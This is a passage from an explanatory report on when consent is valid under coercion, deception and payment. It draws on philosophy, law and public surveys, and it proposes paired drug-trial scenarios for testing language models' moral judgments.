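# Coercion, Deception and Payment: How Language Models Judge Whether Consent Is Valid

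## What consent does and how it can fail

To consent is to permit someone to do something that would otherwise wrong you. A nurse who injects a patient against the patient's will commits an assault, but may give the same injection if the patient has agreed. Sexual ethics, contract law and political philosophy depend on this difference, and consent became the core requirement of medical ethics over the 20th century.

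People also agree to things because someone has threatened them, lied to them, or offered them a great deal of money. Such agreement may not permit anything. Researchers now give stories about cases like these to language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to answer in ordinary prose, and compare the models' verdicts with public opinion and legal doctrine. The comparison works only if the question means the same thing in each case, and "Did she consent?" can mean several things.

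### Consent as a waiver

The usual account of consent starts from a person's right over her own body. DeGrazia and Millum (2021), in *Autonomy*, hold that a competent person has this right, and that it gives her a claim against everyone else not to be touched without her permission. Each such claim has a corresponding duty. If a patient has a claim that a nurse not inject her, the nurse owes it to the patient not to do so. To consent is to waive the claim.

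*Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent* (Demaree-Cotton and Sommers, 2022) describes the steps by which consent to sex works, and the same steps apply when a nurse uses a needle on a patient. At first the patient has a right not to be pricked, and the nurse has a duty not to do it. By agreeing, the patient temporarily gives up that right for this one act. The nurse's duty then lapses, so going ahead does not violate the patient's right. Sommers, in *Commonsense Consent*, quotes the legal theorist Heidi Hurd, who wrote that consent turns "a trespass into a dinner party; a battery into a handshake". According to *Consent and Normativity*, philosophers and ordinary people almost universally accept that valid consent has this power. They disagree about when consent is valid.

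A waiver covers only what the person agreed to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes consent as one person agreeing to another's doing something under a certain description. A man who lets a physician touch his testicles as part of a cancer examination has consented to an examination, and if the physician is doing something else, the man has not consented to it.

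Valid consent also removes only one objection to an act, that it wrongs the person who consented. *Consenting under Third-Party Coercion* (2022) distinguishes conduct that does not wrong a particular person from conduct that is not wrong all things considered. If two adults validly consent to an affair, neither wrongs the other, but the affair may still be wrong because one of them is married. Conversely, an act without valid consent is occasionally justified, though it needs a strong justification. DeGrazia and Millum regard rights as very important but not absolute, and they think it perfectly legitimate for a hospital to require a patient with infectious tuberculosis to accept isolation.

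A refusal can be binding even when it rests on a misunderstanding. Suppose a patient turns down a safe and useful operation because he has misunderstood a simple medical fact, and there is no time to correct him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, current medical practice still forbids the doctors to strap him down and operate. The waiver account can explain this. The patient keeps his claim until he gives it up, and he does not need to be well informed to keep it. The conditions below apply only to giving up the claim, which is what consent does.

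The vocabulary varies between fields. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that what bioethicists call "invalid consent" is often "lack of consent" to specialists in contract law. Sommers calls the bare "yes" assent, however it was obtained. In this report, valid consent means agreement that succeeds in permitting the act, and vitiated consent means expressed agreement that fails to permit the act because of how someone obtained it. A model asked whether a character "consented" may answer only whether she said yes. To avoid this problem with human participants, Demaree-Cotton and Sommers asked how much they agreed with three statements: that the doctor had the patient's permission, that the doctor would be acting without the patient's consent, and that the patient's "yes" did not count as consent. They reversed the scores on the second and third and averaged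 all three.

### Three conditions

The Stanford entry summarizes valid consent as "sufficiently capacitated, informed, and voluntary consent". Millum and Bromwich give much the same list in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*. Some bioethicists count five conditions by splitting "informed" into disclosure and understanding and adding an outward sign of agreement, such as a signature or an outstretched arm.

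**Capacity** is the ability to understand and weigh a choice. DeGrazia and Millum treat it as a threshold. People above it differ in how well they reason, but all have the same right to decide, even foolishly. The threshold depends on the decision. A person may be able to choose her clothes, or even her ordinary medical care, without being able to weigh a place in a clinical trial. Assessors at the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health therefore test whether a prospective participant understands the risks, benefits and purpose of the particular study. It is a separate question whether a person must use this ability when deciding or need only have it.

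**Information** means knowing the facts that bear on the choice. Nobody can know all of them, and a trial participant needs to know the main risks of the trial far more than the history of the disease. The Stanford entry describes three legal standards for what a doctor must disclose: what professionals in the field conventionally mention, what a reasonable patient would find relevant, or what the particular patient would find relevant given her own values. Even after a clear explanation, many participants overestimate what the trial will do for them. Some philosophers think a fair chance to understand is enough for valid consent, while others require actual understanding. There is more agreement that consent remains valid when no one has yet discovered a risk, and that a lie about a relevant risk invalidates it.

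**Voluntariness** means that the choice is sufficiently free of control by others. Threats are the standard way it fails. Pressure alone does not invalidate consent, as DeGrazia and Millum show with a surgeon who honestly tells a patient that he will die without an operation. The patient has about as little choice as someone facing an armed robber, but his consent is valid because the surgeon did not create the danger and is offering a way out of it. Milder influence can be wrong without invalidating consent. In another of their cases, a cancer patient has refused chemotherapy, and his doctors send in a young colleague he is fond of, who charms him into accepting. DeGrazia and Millum think that this manipulation needs a justification but that his consent is still valid.

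The word "sufficiently" matters in the definition because the standard for valid consent rises with the stakes. Hardly anyone thinks a nurse must explain every remote risk of a routine blood test, and US regulations waive the information requirement for some research that carries no more than minimal risk. A story meant to test judgments about consent should therefore involve a serious risk, or a reader may excuse a defect in the consent as too small to matter.

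### Three questions about one story

Suppose a robber says "Your money or your life" and the victim hands over a wallet. The robber acts wrongly. The victim does nothing wrong by agreeing, but the consent is invalid, so it gives the robber no right to the wallet.

A permissibility verdict is a judgment on whether a named person's act is morally allowed. If a researcher asks a language model only "Was this permissible?", a "yes" may mean that the victim was entitled to give in. Recording that answer as "the consent was valid" would then reverse its meaning.

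Demaree-Cotton and Sommers found that people can answer even the first two questions differently. In one of their stories, Jessica is in hospital, and Sam asks if he can sell a diamond bracelet that is precious to her. Sam cares only about the money and suspects that she will regret it. Jessica is clear-headed but says yes without giving it any thought. On a scale from 1 to 7, readers rated the validity of her consent at 4.80 on average and the permissibility of Sam's conduct at 2.43. Although they thought Sam had behaved badly, 57% of them said that the stranger who bought the bracelet was now its rightful owner. The sample was small (153 people across three versions, after the researchers excluded nearly half of those they had recruited), but the difference between the two ratings is large.

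The mismatch can also run in the other direction. A woman's family might threaten her until she agrees to give a relative a kidney, while the surgeon has no way of knowing. *Consent Under Pressure* (2014) argues that an illegitimate, controlling threat from a third party makes consent invalid, just as a threat from the person asking for it would. If so, the surgeon operates without valid consent, yet few people would blame the surgeon. The paper adds that even if the person who receives consent knows it is invalid, that knowledge does not settle what they should do.

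The person who agrees may be foolish without doing wrong, like Jessica, or may do wrong while consenting validly, like the married partner in an affair. Neither foolishness nor wrongdoing on her part affects whether her consent is valid.

### Scenario pairs and flips

A verdict on a single story is hard to interpret. If a model judges a threatened volunteer's consent to a risky drug trial invalid, the reason may be the threat or a general tendency to object to such trials. A scenario pair helps separate these explanations. It consists of two short stories that differ in one morally relevant fact, such as whether the recruiter disclosed a risk. A flip is a change of verdict between the two. If the model accepts the consent without the threat and rejects it with the threat, a general tendency to object to risky trials cannot explain the flip.

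Jessica's story shows how a flip differs from a mere shift in ratings. The midpoint of the scale is 4. When Jessica thought carefully before agreeing, readers rated her consent at 5.84. When she was equally lucid but careless, the rating fell by about a point, to 4.80, which is still on the valid side. When powerful medication had left her unable to think the choice through, it fell to 2.75. Only the medication reversed the average verdict. (Different people read the different versions, so these are averages across groups and no individual changed his or her mind. A researcher can give a model both versions in separate conversations.)

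The same experiment shows how easily a pair can differ in more than its writer intended. The careless version included an explicit statement that nothing was interfering with Jessica's ability to think, but some readers did not believe it and wrote that surgery or exhaustion must have affected her. Part of the drop from 5.84 to 4.80 may therefore reflect doubts about her capacity rather than carelessness itself.

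*The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) applied the method to language models. It compared eight models' ratings of consent after a lie about what the act fundamentally was and after a lie about a fact that mattered to the person but didn't change the nature of the act. Seven of the eight rated consent higher after the second kind of lie, though a higher rating is not by itself a flip.

### Maya and the drug trial

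The following story is invented, as an illustration.

> Maya is a healthy adult. A recruiter for a drug trial tells her that the drug carries a 1 in 200 risk of lasting nerve damage. Maya understands this and is free to say no. She joins the trial for $3,000.

Maya meets all three conditions, so her consent is valid. Her payment is not unusual, since DeGrazia and Millum report that studies in which researchers infect healthy volunteers with malaria usually pay several thousand pounds. The risk is more troubling, because an average of one in 200 volunteers would suffer lasting damage. A reader could reasonably think that nobody should run such a trial on healthy people, but that is an objection to the researchers' conduct, and Maya's consent can be valid even if the objection is right.

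Each of the changes below produces a second version of the story to set beside the first.

| Change to the story | What it puts in doubt | Standing of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The recruiter threatens to have Maya dismissed from her job unless she joins | Voluntariness | Widely accepted: her consent is invalid |
| The recruiter knows of the nerve damage and tells Maya that the drug has no lasting side effects | Information | Widely accepted in ethics and law: her consent is invalid |
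| The payment is $60,000 | Whether she can still weigh the risk properly | Disputed |
| Maya is destitute and has no other way to pay for food and shelter | Voluntariness, or the fairness of the deal | Disputed |

DeGrazia and Millum write that a patient's consent to treatment is clearly invalid if he agrees because the doctor threatened him or lied about side effects. Most specialists in their field share this view. But Sommers found that large majorities of the Americans she surveyed regard consent as valid even when deception produced it. A model that accepts Maya's consent after the lie therefore disagrees with most specialists but agrees with much of the public.

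The worry about the $60,000 is that Maya would focus on the money so much that she could no longer think properly about her nerves. The Stanford entry reports that this worry is common among people who work in bioethics but weaker among the philosophers who have examined it, partly because they think offers seldom have this effect. A large sum may also be a good reason to accept a risk.

People disagree about destitution for a different reason. Some think Maya's choice is not voluntary if all her alternatives are dreadful. The Stanford entry counters with the case of a rich patient who must take a very unpleasant drug or die. She has no decent alternative either, yet no one concludes that her doctor is not allowed to treat her. A separate complaint is that the researchers are taking unfair advantage of Maya's poverty, which could be true even if her consent is valid.

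These differences affect which of a model's answers count as errors. A model that judges Maya's consent valid under the threat is wrong by nearly everyone's standard. But some informed people would defend the judgment that her consent is invalid at $60,000 and others would reject it, so a model's giving that answer is not enough to show that it made a mistake.

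## Agreement under threat

Nearly everyone accepts that a serious threat can invalidate Maya's consent, but what counts as a threat is less clear. If a recruiter tells her "no trial, no $3,000", she loses the chance of the money by refusing, and no one thinks that this invalidates her agreement. An employer who tells her "no trial, no job" may be threatening her, even though the wording has the same form.

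### Threats, offers and baselines

Most recent work on coercion starts from a 1969 essay, "Coercion", by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version of his conditions. Suppose that Maya's manager wants her in the trial. On Nozick's account the manager coerces her if and only if all of the following are true:

1. The manager aims to keep her from staying out.
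2. The manager communicates a claim to her.
3. According to the claim, if she stays out, the manager will bring about something that makes staying out less attractive to her than joining.
4. She finds the claim credible.
5. She joins.
6. Part of her reason for joining is to make the threatened consequence less likely.

The last condition excludes threats that do not affect the person's decision. If Maya had already decided to join for the money, the manager has behaved badly but has not coerced her. Joseph Millum's *Consent Under Pressure* takes the same view of a wife who wanted to join a study before her husband told her to. She may live in "deplorable subjugation", but her enrollment is not involuntary. A control version of Maya's story therefore keeps the threat but removes its influence on her decision.

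The third condition is more problematic because offers also satisfy it. A salesman who will provide a holiday only if the customer pays makes refusing less attractive than paying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "Your money or your life" could be said by a robber or by a company selling a life-saving drug.

Philosophers distinguish threats from offers by comparing the proposal with a baseline. A proposal is a threat if the outcome the recipient likes less would leave her worse off than the baseline, and an offer if it would not. The robber's victim would normally keep both her money and her life, so refusing leaves her worse off than normal. The salesman's customer would normally have no free holiday, so refusing leaves her no worse off.

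Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". The word "expected" is ambiguous. Expecting the sun to rise is only a prediction, while expecting people to keep their promises also means thinking that they should. The baseline can therefore be what would probably happen without the proposal or what others owe the person. The two often coincide, but not always.

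| Proposal | Compared with what would normally happen | Compared with what others owe the person |
|---|---|---|
| A robber: "Your money or your life" | Threat | Threat |
| A slave owner: "Do this, or I will beat you as usual" | Offer | Threat |
| A passer-by who would otherwise have walked on: "Sign over your property, or I leave you to drown" | Offer | Threat |
| A woman to her idle boyfriend: "Pay rent or we break up" | Threat | Offer |
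| A salesman: "Pay, or no holiday" | Offer | Offer |

Nozick's own example is a slave owner who beats his slave regularly and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. The slave would rather do the task than be beaten, so we compare the beating with the baseline. If the baseline is what usually happens, refusing leaves him no worse off, and the proposal is an offer. But nobody has the right to beat him at all, so the proposal is a threat when the baseline is what the owner owes him. Most people would say that the slave is coerced.

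Nozick's solution was to use the baseline the recipient prefers when the two differ, and the slave prefers the one without beatings. The philosopher Michael Gorr asked why the recipient's preferences should matter only in those cases. But if they always set the baseline, ordinary commerce becomes coercive. Customers would prefer free electricity, so a company that cuts off people who do not pay would be threatening them.

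Alan Wertheimer's 1987 book, also called *Coercion*, always uses what others owe the person as the baseline. His test has two parts. The proposer must indicate that refusal will leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be, usually by proposing to violate her rights. She must also have no reasonable choice but to give in. What counts as reasonable depends on the demand. Someone threatened with a beating might have no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, but she could reasonably refuse to commit murder.

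The second part deals with trivial threats. Millum imagines a robber who says, "Your money or I mock you!" Being mocked is unpleasant, but we expect people to put up with it, so a victim who pays could hardly claim that the robber forced him to. In *Kaplan v. Kaplan* (1962), an American court similarly held that a wife's threat to publicize her husband's affair was too weak to control his will. Millum's explanation is that the victim of a powerful threat loses control over a decision that belongs to him, while the victim of a weak one largely keeps it.

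If coercion means threatening to wrong someone, as Wertheimer holds, it is hard to say that the police can justifiably coerce a burglar. *Coercive Wage Offers*, a 1981 paper by David Zimmerman, makes a related point, that coercion is wrong because it undermines freedom. A person can lose freedom even if no one violates her rights. Joel Feinberg avoided baselines and measured the pressure that a proposal puts on a person's will. But on that view an extremely tempting offer can coerce, and so can a threat to pat someone on the back, if he is terrified of it.

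I would not expect one definition to satisfy everyone here.

These disputes do not affect the central cases, though. Almost every account counts a threat as coercion if it puts someone below both baselines and she could not reasonably resist it.

### Maya's employer

Suppose Maya works for the company running the trial, and her manager says he will fire her unless she joins. Without the proposal, she would have kept her job. Most people would also say that an employer has a duty not to threaten its employees' jobs to make them risk nerve damage. The proposal is therefore a threat on both baselines. Whether it controls her decision depends on her circumstances. If she has no savings and no prospect of other work, she cannot reasonably refuse, and the company does not have her valid consent to give her the drug.

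This is slightly less clear where the law lets employers dismiss staff for no reason. Someone could argue that Maya then has no right to her job, so the manager is not threatening to take away anything he owes her. Blackmail raises the same puzzle. It may be permissible to reveal a man's affair, and he is free to give away $1,000, yet many people think it wrong to demand $1,000 from him for keeping quiet. If they are right, someone can be free to do a thing and still be wrong to threaten it. The writer of a test story can avoid the puzzle by giving Maya a contract that protects her from dismissal.

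### Maya's partner

Now suppose the company has threatened no one, but Maya's partner says he will leave her unless she joins. The researcher doesn't know about this.

On Millum's account, her consent is invalid only if the threat is both controlling and illegitimate. It may well be controlling, since he observes that losing a partner can be much worse than a broken nose. But it is usually legitimate, because partners are generally free to leave. In the rent example from the table, Flora's boyfriend, Ivan, gets a job and pays because he is afraid of losing her, and the money is still hers. (Millum calls this a legitimate threat and Wertheimer would not call it coercion, but the payment is valid on both views.) Millum also cites a 2009 paper by Paul Appelbaum and two colleagues, who think that a spouse may have the right to threaten to leave unless the other enters a study that treats a drinking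 problem.

By this reasoning, Maya's consent is valid. A reader could disagree, since an ultimatum about rent or drinking concerns the couple's life together, while this one pushes Maya to risk her health for $3,000. Millum leaves open exactly which threats are legitimate. A model's verdict on this case is therefore weak evidence of whether it understands coercion.

If the partner threatens to beat Maya, the threat is clearly illegitimate. Millum argues that her consent is then invalid. The partner leaves her only one reasonable option, so he is in effect making her decision, which he has no authority to make. Valid consent requires the person with that authority to make the decision herself, and Maya has not done so. This argument does not depend on who receives the consent.

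He supports the argument with a case about money. A man threatens to beat a woman unless she gives $500 to someone else, who doesn't know about the threat and puts the cash in his mattress. Once she is safe, she asks for it back. The recipient ought to return it, which suggests that it never became his. His ignorance excuses him for accepting it, as it would excuse the researcher who enrolls Maya, but it doesn't make the consent valid in either case.

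Researchers who have reason to suspect coercion must find out more. Millum discusses a genetic study of high blood pressure in Nigeria, in which 47% of the married women from one town reported asking their husbands' permission before enrolling. Some of them may have been making an ordinary shared decision, and others may have been submitting to threats. Asking questions can also put a woman in danger, because a violent husband may punish her for arousing suspicion.

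According to Millum, a recipient who does discover the threat may act on the invalid consent only if doing so is a reasonable joint decision, meaning one that the two would reach if each took the other's point of view as seriously as their own. In his example, someone will beat the victim unless she sells her bicycle for $100. She would most like the buyer to give her $100 and let her keep the bicycle, but she would much rather sell it than be beaten. The buyer needs a bicycle to get to work and cannot afford to give her the money. Neither can reasonably ask the other to accept the worst outcome, so the sale is their best joint choice and he may buy the bicycle.

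The buyer may not go ahead if he could easily do something the victim would prefer. In the Nigerian study, researchers could tell the husband that his wife did not meet the entry criteria. If he insists that she take part, they could put a plaster on her arm as if they had drawn blood. Millum thinks they may enroll a woman under such a threat only if they cannot protect her in a way she would prefer.

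Not everyone accepts that the consent is invalid. Franklin Miller and Wertheimer consider a woman whose pimp will beat her unless she earns $500 that evening, and who offers a client sex for $100. They argue that the client is not guilty of rape, even if he knows of the threat, and that her consent can therefore be valid. Millum replies that a client who can spare $100 could give it to her without having sex, so if he knows about the threat and insists on sex, he is using the threat himself.

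More recent papers also disagree about whether consent given under a third party's threat is valid. Gerver (2021), in *Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, holds that it is valid if the person's options include everything the recipient has a duty to offer her, and nothing autonomy-reducing that he has a duty not to offer. *Consenting Under Coercion* (Bajaj and Tomlin 2023) defends the intermediate view that it is partially valid. *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion* (Enoch 2024) starts with the case of a man who hires a bodyguard because a criminal has threatened him. The man pays out of fear, yet the bodyguard clearly owns the wages. Millum could answer that the criminal never demanded that the man hire a bodyguard, and so did not make that decision for him. Still, a model that accepts consent under a third party's threat agrees with some philosophers. But Bajaj and Tomlin report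 that everyone agrees consent is invalid when the person who receives it also made the threat.

### Does poverty coerce?

In the last version nobody threatens Maya. She is destitute, and the trial is her only way to pay for food and shelter. The argument that her consent is void runs as follows:

1. Consent is valid only if the person has an acceptable alternative to agreeing.
2. A destitute person who can get food and shelter only by joining a trial has no acceptable alternative.
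3. Therefore her consent to the trial is not valid.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the second premise is plausible, but the first is false as it stands. Like the rich patient who must take an unpleasant drug or die, a patient with appendicitis has no acceptable alternative to treatment, yet almost no one thinks his consent is invalid. Anyone who wants to keep the conclusion must therefore find a difference between Maya and the patient with appendicitis.

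Consent can be valid even when other people caused the trouble that led to it. Appendicitis is a natural misfortune, while other people's decisions help to create poverty, but a stabbing victim can also validly consent to surgery. The attacker did not stab him to make him agree to an operation. Likewise, whoever is responsible for Maya's poverty was probably not trying to get her into a drug trial. Her case differs from that of the woman whose partner threatens to beat her, because the partner is directing that woman's choice.

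The case changes if the people making the offer are keeping Maya poor. Zimmerman imagined an employer who offers a destitute person on an island just enough to live on. If the employer has also stopped people from building boats, so that the worker cannot leave for something better, Zimmerman calls the offer coercive. His baseline is what the worker would have had without the employer's interference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the coercion lies in blocking the boats, and that the dispute over whether the offer itself coerces may be mostly about words. Either way, a sponsor that shut Maya out of other work and then recruited her would have coerced her.

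A defender of the argument might say instead that the researchers owe Maya help. The drowning man in the table has a right to be rescued, so a passer-by who demands the man's property in return is threatening to withhold a rescue he owes him. If researchers had a duty to feed Maya whether or not she joined, "join or go hungry" would be a threat too. Few people think researchers owe this to every poor person they might recruit, though researchers may owe more to people they already treat or employ. The argument would then depend on a claim about researchers' duties, and Maya's lack of alternatives would no longer be enough to support it.

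Joan McGregor explains coercion in terms of bargaining power. In her view, a stronger party coerces a weaker one who depends on it if it can influence whether something very bad happens to her and takes advantage of that influence. This view can handle the surgeon case, because the surgeon has enormous power over the patient but need not take advantage of it. In Maya's case, the validity of her consent would depend on whether the researchers treat her unfairly. Wertheimer and others would call unfair treatment exploitation, and hold that a person can validly consent to an exploitative deal.

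The original argument therefore fails, and the repaired versions depend on facts that the story of a destitute volunteer does not include. To be consistent, a model that judges Maya's consent invalid merely because she is poor should also judge the appendicitis patient's consent invalid.

### Pressure without a threat

People also agree to things because refusing would be awkward. One of Millum's examples is an articulate 16-year-old who joins an epilepsy study as a healthy volunteer because his mother will "be mad" if he doesn't. Millum thinks his consent is probably valid, since a boy in his position can be expected to withstand a parent's annoyance. That judgment depends on estimating how hard it is to refuse, which people often get wrong.

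Sommers and Bohns tested this in *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent* with students at an American university. Before the study supposedly began, an experimenter asked each of 103 students to unlock their phone and hand it over so that the experimenter could take it out of the room and "check for some things". Another 100 students only imagined the request and predicted what they would do. Of the students who were asked, 97% handed over their phones. Of those who imagined it, 28% predicted that they would, and 14% thought that a reasonable person would.

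The students who faced the request also felt less free to refuse. They averaged 3.28 on a scale from 1 to 7 that combined ratings of how free, easy, comfortable, awkward and pressured it felt to refuse, while those who imagined the request expected 4.14.

A second experiment added a warning for some students that they could refuse without losing their place in the study or their pay. Of those who heard or read the warning, 81% knew that they could refuse without penalty. Among the students who faced the request, 83% of those warned complied, compared with 90% of those not warned. With only 105 people, this difference could easily be due to chance, so the warning may have had a modest effect or none. It did not make the students feel significantly freer to refuse. Sommers and Bohns conclude that people comply for social reasons and not because they lack information.

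The researchers were concerned with police searches, which American courts allow without a warrant if the person agrees voluntarily. In one six-month period in 2006, Los Angeles police asked 16,228 drivers for permission to search, and all but three agreed. Online participants guessed, on average, that 65% had agreed, even though the researchers offered a bonus for accuracy. *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance* (Sommers and Bohns, 2024) found the same gap: 92% complied, and 27% predicted that they would. The gap also appeared in bag searches and in a more representative sample.

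High compliance does not prove that the consent was invalid. Nobody threatened the students, and some may have trusted the experimenter or had little to hide. But the experiments do show that people who read about a request underestimate how many others will agree to it and how unfree those others will feel. The human ratings that researchers compare with a model's answers also come from people who only read about the request. If a model rates the pressure in a polite request higher than human readers do, the human readers may be wrong.

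### Tests of language models

A search found no published test that gives language models matched stories of consent with and without a threat. The closest tests measure something else.

Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, gave six models stories in nine languages, including some about a predatory state extracting money from people. The models rated how acceptable certain acts were from 1 to 5, including making an informal payment to a government official to obtain a permit. That rating concerns whether the payer acts permissibly, as one might ask about a robbery victim who hands over a wallet. It leaves open whether the official has any right to the money.

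The stories came in matched pairs, but the two versions differed in whether the text named the institution's failure. The official's demand did not vary, so comparing them cannot show how a threat affects a model's judgment. Powdthavee was studying differences between languages, and found that when the text did not name the failure, models tended to rate acts in the stories of state extraction as less acceptable in Danish and Japanese than in Hindi and Bengali. Results from testing officials' threats only in English might therefore not hold in other languages.

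*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) comes closer in its method. It pairs each scenario that puts a moral norm under pressure with a control version, which replaces the sentence that creates the incentive with mundane filler and keeps the same choices. But the pressure is a temptation to break the norm, and no one uses it to extract another person's consent. The same method would suit Maya's story. A control version would replace the manager's threat with a sentence about, say, the clinic's opening hours and leave every other word unchanged.

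## Lies and concealed risks

Suppose a recruiter lies to Maya that the drug has no lasting side effects, and she believes it. She still has all her options, including turning down the trial, but she cannot weigh the 1 in 200 risk of nerve damage. Most specialists conclude that her consent is invalid. They disagree about why, and the reason determines which other lies would invalidate consent and whether keeping quiet about a risk would too.

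### Deal-breakers

A deal-breaker is a fact that would make someone refuse if she knew it. The philosopher Tom Dougherty gives deal-breakers the widest role. Dougherty (2013), in *No Way Around Consent*, holds that deception vitiates consent whenever it concerns a fact that is material to the person's decision. He is writing about sex, but he takes the principle from consent in general. The reasoning behind it, as Sommers summarizes it, is that the deceiver does something outside the range of possibilities that the other person intends to allow. Applied to Maya, the argument runs as follows:

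1. Maya's consent permits only what she intends to allow.
2. She does not intend to allow anyone to give her a drug that can cause lasting nerve damage.
3. The trial drug can cause lasting nerve damage.
4. Therefore her consent does not permit the researchers to give her the trial drug.

The first premise fits the idea that consent is a waiver. Someone who gives up a claim decides how much of it to give up, and Dougherty thinks she decides which features of the act matter. In an example from the philosophers Danielle Bromwich and Joseph Millum, Riya has made it clear to Owen that she will not sleep with anyone who is in a relationship. Owen falsely says he is single, and they have sex, but Riya had agreed to sex with a single man.

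The second premise is harder to establish. Riya stated her condition, but Maya may never have thought about her nerves, in which case we know only that she would have refused if someone had told her about the risk. Someone who buys a coat today might have waited if she had known about tomorrow's sale, but she still intends to buy it. The argument is therefore most convincing when the person has stated her condition. The writer of a test story can arrange this by having Maya ask about lasting side effects.

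Another problem is that none of the premises mentions a lie. If the argument is sound, Maya's consent also fails when the researchers do not know about the nerve damage, because the drug is just as dangerous. Yet there is wide agreement that consent to an undiscovered risk is valid. Dougherty regards consent as an act of communication, so he could reply that its limits depend on what Maya conveyed to the researchers. If she simply said yes to the drug, her consent covers the undiscovered risk. But then it is harder to explain why her consent would not also cover a risk that the recruiter lied about, if she never mentioned that risk either.

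In a 2017 reply to Dougherty, Neil Manson objects that deal-breakers vary in strength. As Sommers describes his position, a "fantastically strong" deal-breaker, such as a lover's identity, can void consent, while a weak one, such as the lover's occupation, does not. Suppose that Maya, had she known about the nerve damage, would have refused $3,000 but accepted $3,500, so that the risk is only barely a deal-breaker. Her consent is invalid under Dougherty's principle but could be valid under Manson's distinction. Manson avoids the result that every trivial lie voids consent, but he then has to say how strong a deal-breaker must be. Many people would also think that the recruiter had no right to Maya's agreement after lying about lasting damage to her body, even if another $500 would have persuaded her.

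Bromwich and Millum agree with Dougherty that Riya's consent is invalid, but they explain this by what the deceiver does. On their view, a person who deceives someone about a matter that is his to decide interferes with his decision and so violates a duty to him. Whether to accept a risk of nerve damage is Maya's decision, so a recruiter who lies about the risk cannot rely on her consent. Researchers who don't know about the risk have not interfered, so her consent to them can be valid. This explanation accounts for why consent can be valid when a risk is undiscovered, and it does not depend on how much money would have changed her mind. But people may refuse sex or a drug trial for any reason, so nearly as many lies may invalidate consent on this view as on Dougherty's.

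### Keeping quiet

Now suppose the recruiter tells no lies. He describes the schedule and the injections accurately. He knows about the nerve damage but does not mention it, and Maya does not ask.

Whether the recruiter's silence is as bad as a lie depends on whether he owes Maya the information. Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer hold that people who seek consent have a duty to disclose information. This duty is stronger in a clinic than in a market, where buyers expect to look after themselves. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), an American federal court required doctors to tell patients about the inherent and potential hazards of a proposed treatment. If the recruiter has a similar duty, Maya can reasonably assume that he would have mentioned any serious risk, so his silence misleads her in much the same way as a lie would.

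Courts nevertheless often classify lies and concealed risks differently. In *Duncan v. Scottsdale Medical Imaging* (2003), the Arizona Supreme Court held that a patient can sue for battery, the legal wrong of unauthorized touching, if a health care provider obtained consent by fraud or misrepresentation. But in *Cobbs v. Grant* (1972), the California Supreme Court reserved battery for operations the patient had not consented to, and treated failure to disclose a risk as negligence. Under that rule, Maya consented, but the researchers failed to take proper care in informing her. A philosopher who thinks valid consent requires disclosure can accept this as a rule about lawsuits and still deny that her consent was valid.

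| What happens | Standing of Maya's consent |
|---|---|
| The recruiter knows of the nerve damage and says that the drug has no lasting side effects | Widely accepted in ethics and law: invalid |
| He knows of it and does not mention it | Invalid if consent requires him to disclose it, though some courts would call his silence negligence |
| Nobody has discovered it | Widely accepted: valid |
| He says that the injection contains only vitamins | Invalid on almost every view |
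| He lies about side effects, but Maya has already read about the nerve damage and accepts the risk | Valid, because the lie plays no part in her decision |

The last row is a control with the same lie as the first, so a model that reacts only to the recruiter's dishonesty would reject the consent in both.

### Essential and material lies

Lawyers have long thought the distinction between essential and material lies important. An essential lie is about what the thing or act fundamentally is. If the recruiter says that the injection contains only vitamins, Maya has not agreed to take an experimental drug. A material lie is about a fact that matters to her decision but does not change the nature of the act. If he says that the drug is harmless, she knows that she is taking an experimental drug but is wrong about what it may do to her.

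The common law traditionally distinguishes "fraud in the factum", a lie about what the person is agreeing to, from "fraud in the inducement", a lie about something else that persuades the person to agree. Only fraud in the factum defeats consent, because the act is then not the one the person agreed to. Courts have relied on this doctrine chiefly in rape cases. A man who passes off sex as a medical procedure or impersonates a woman's husband commits fraud in the factum, while one who lies about where he went to college commits fraud in the inducement.

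Critics say the doctrine can give either result, depending on how one chooses to describe what the person agreed to. Maya agreed to "a drug" and got one, but she also agreed to "a drug with no lasting side effects" and didn't get that. Dougherty also endorses the legal scholar Jed Rubenfeld's criticism that making an exception for sex looks arbitrary, since fraud in the inducement ordinarily does void consent in cases of larceny, trespass and contract.

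Rubenfeld and Dougherty draw opposite conclusions from this. Rubenfeld thinks it absurd to call a man a rapist for lying about his college, so he proposes that rape law should protect people's physical control over their bodies rather than their sexual autonomy. Dougherty replies that people sometimes agree to give up physical control during sex, for example by letting a partner tie them up. Rubenfeld still has to ask whether they consented to being tied up, and a lie can void that consent too. Dougherty therefore accepts that obtaining sex by material deception is a serious wrong, but he would allow the law to treat it as a lesser offence than forcible rape, under a different name.

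Readers of a test story can also judge whether someone consented separately from whether a crime occurred. Someone who declines to say that a lying doctor committed battery may think that the patient consented, or may only find the charge too severe. Asking about the crime is therefore a poor way to learn what readers think about consent.

### What the public says about deceived patients

Sommers gave American adults recruited online short stories about deception. In each story, someone with a stated or obvious deal-breaker says yes after the other party deliberately lies about it, rather than just keeping quiet. Participants used a slider from 0 ("Not at all") to 100 ("Very much") to rate whether the person had consented.

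| Act agreed to | Subject of the lie | Participants | Average consent rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elective ankle surgery | Whether insurance will pay | 97 | 66.60 |
| A brain scan for research | Purpose of the research | 51 | 72.55 |
| Buying a house | Termites | 48 | 73.31 |
| Sex | Being married | 100 | 77.17 |
| Sex | HIV status (the partner becomes infected) | 52 | 49.42 |

In the surgery story, Marvin would refuse an operation on his ankle if he had to pay for it himself. His doctor tells him that the insurer will pay, knowing that it will not. Two thirds of participants gave a rating above the midpoint, and 35% gave the maximum of 100. In the research story, Deborah wants to join a study only if it serves an important cause, such as curing a serious illness. The investigator tells her that he is studying Alzheimer's disease, but he is testing whether men are innately better than women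 at mathematical reasoning. He answers her questions about risk honestly.

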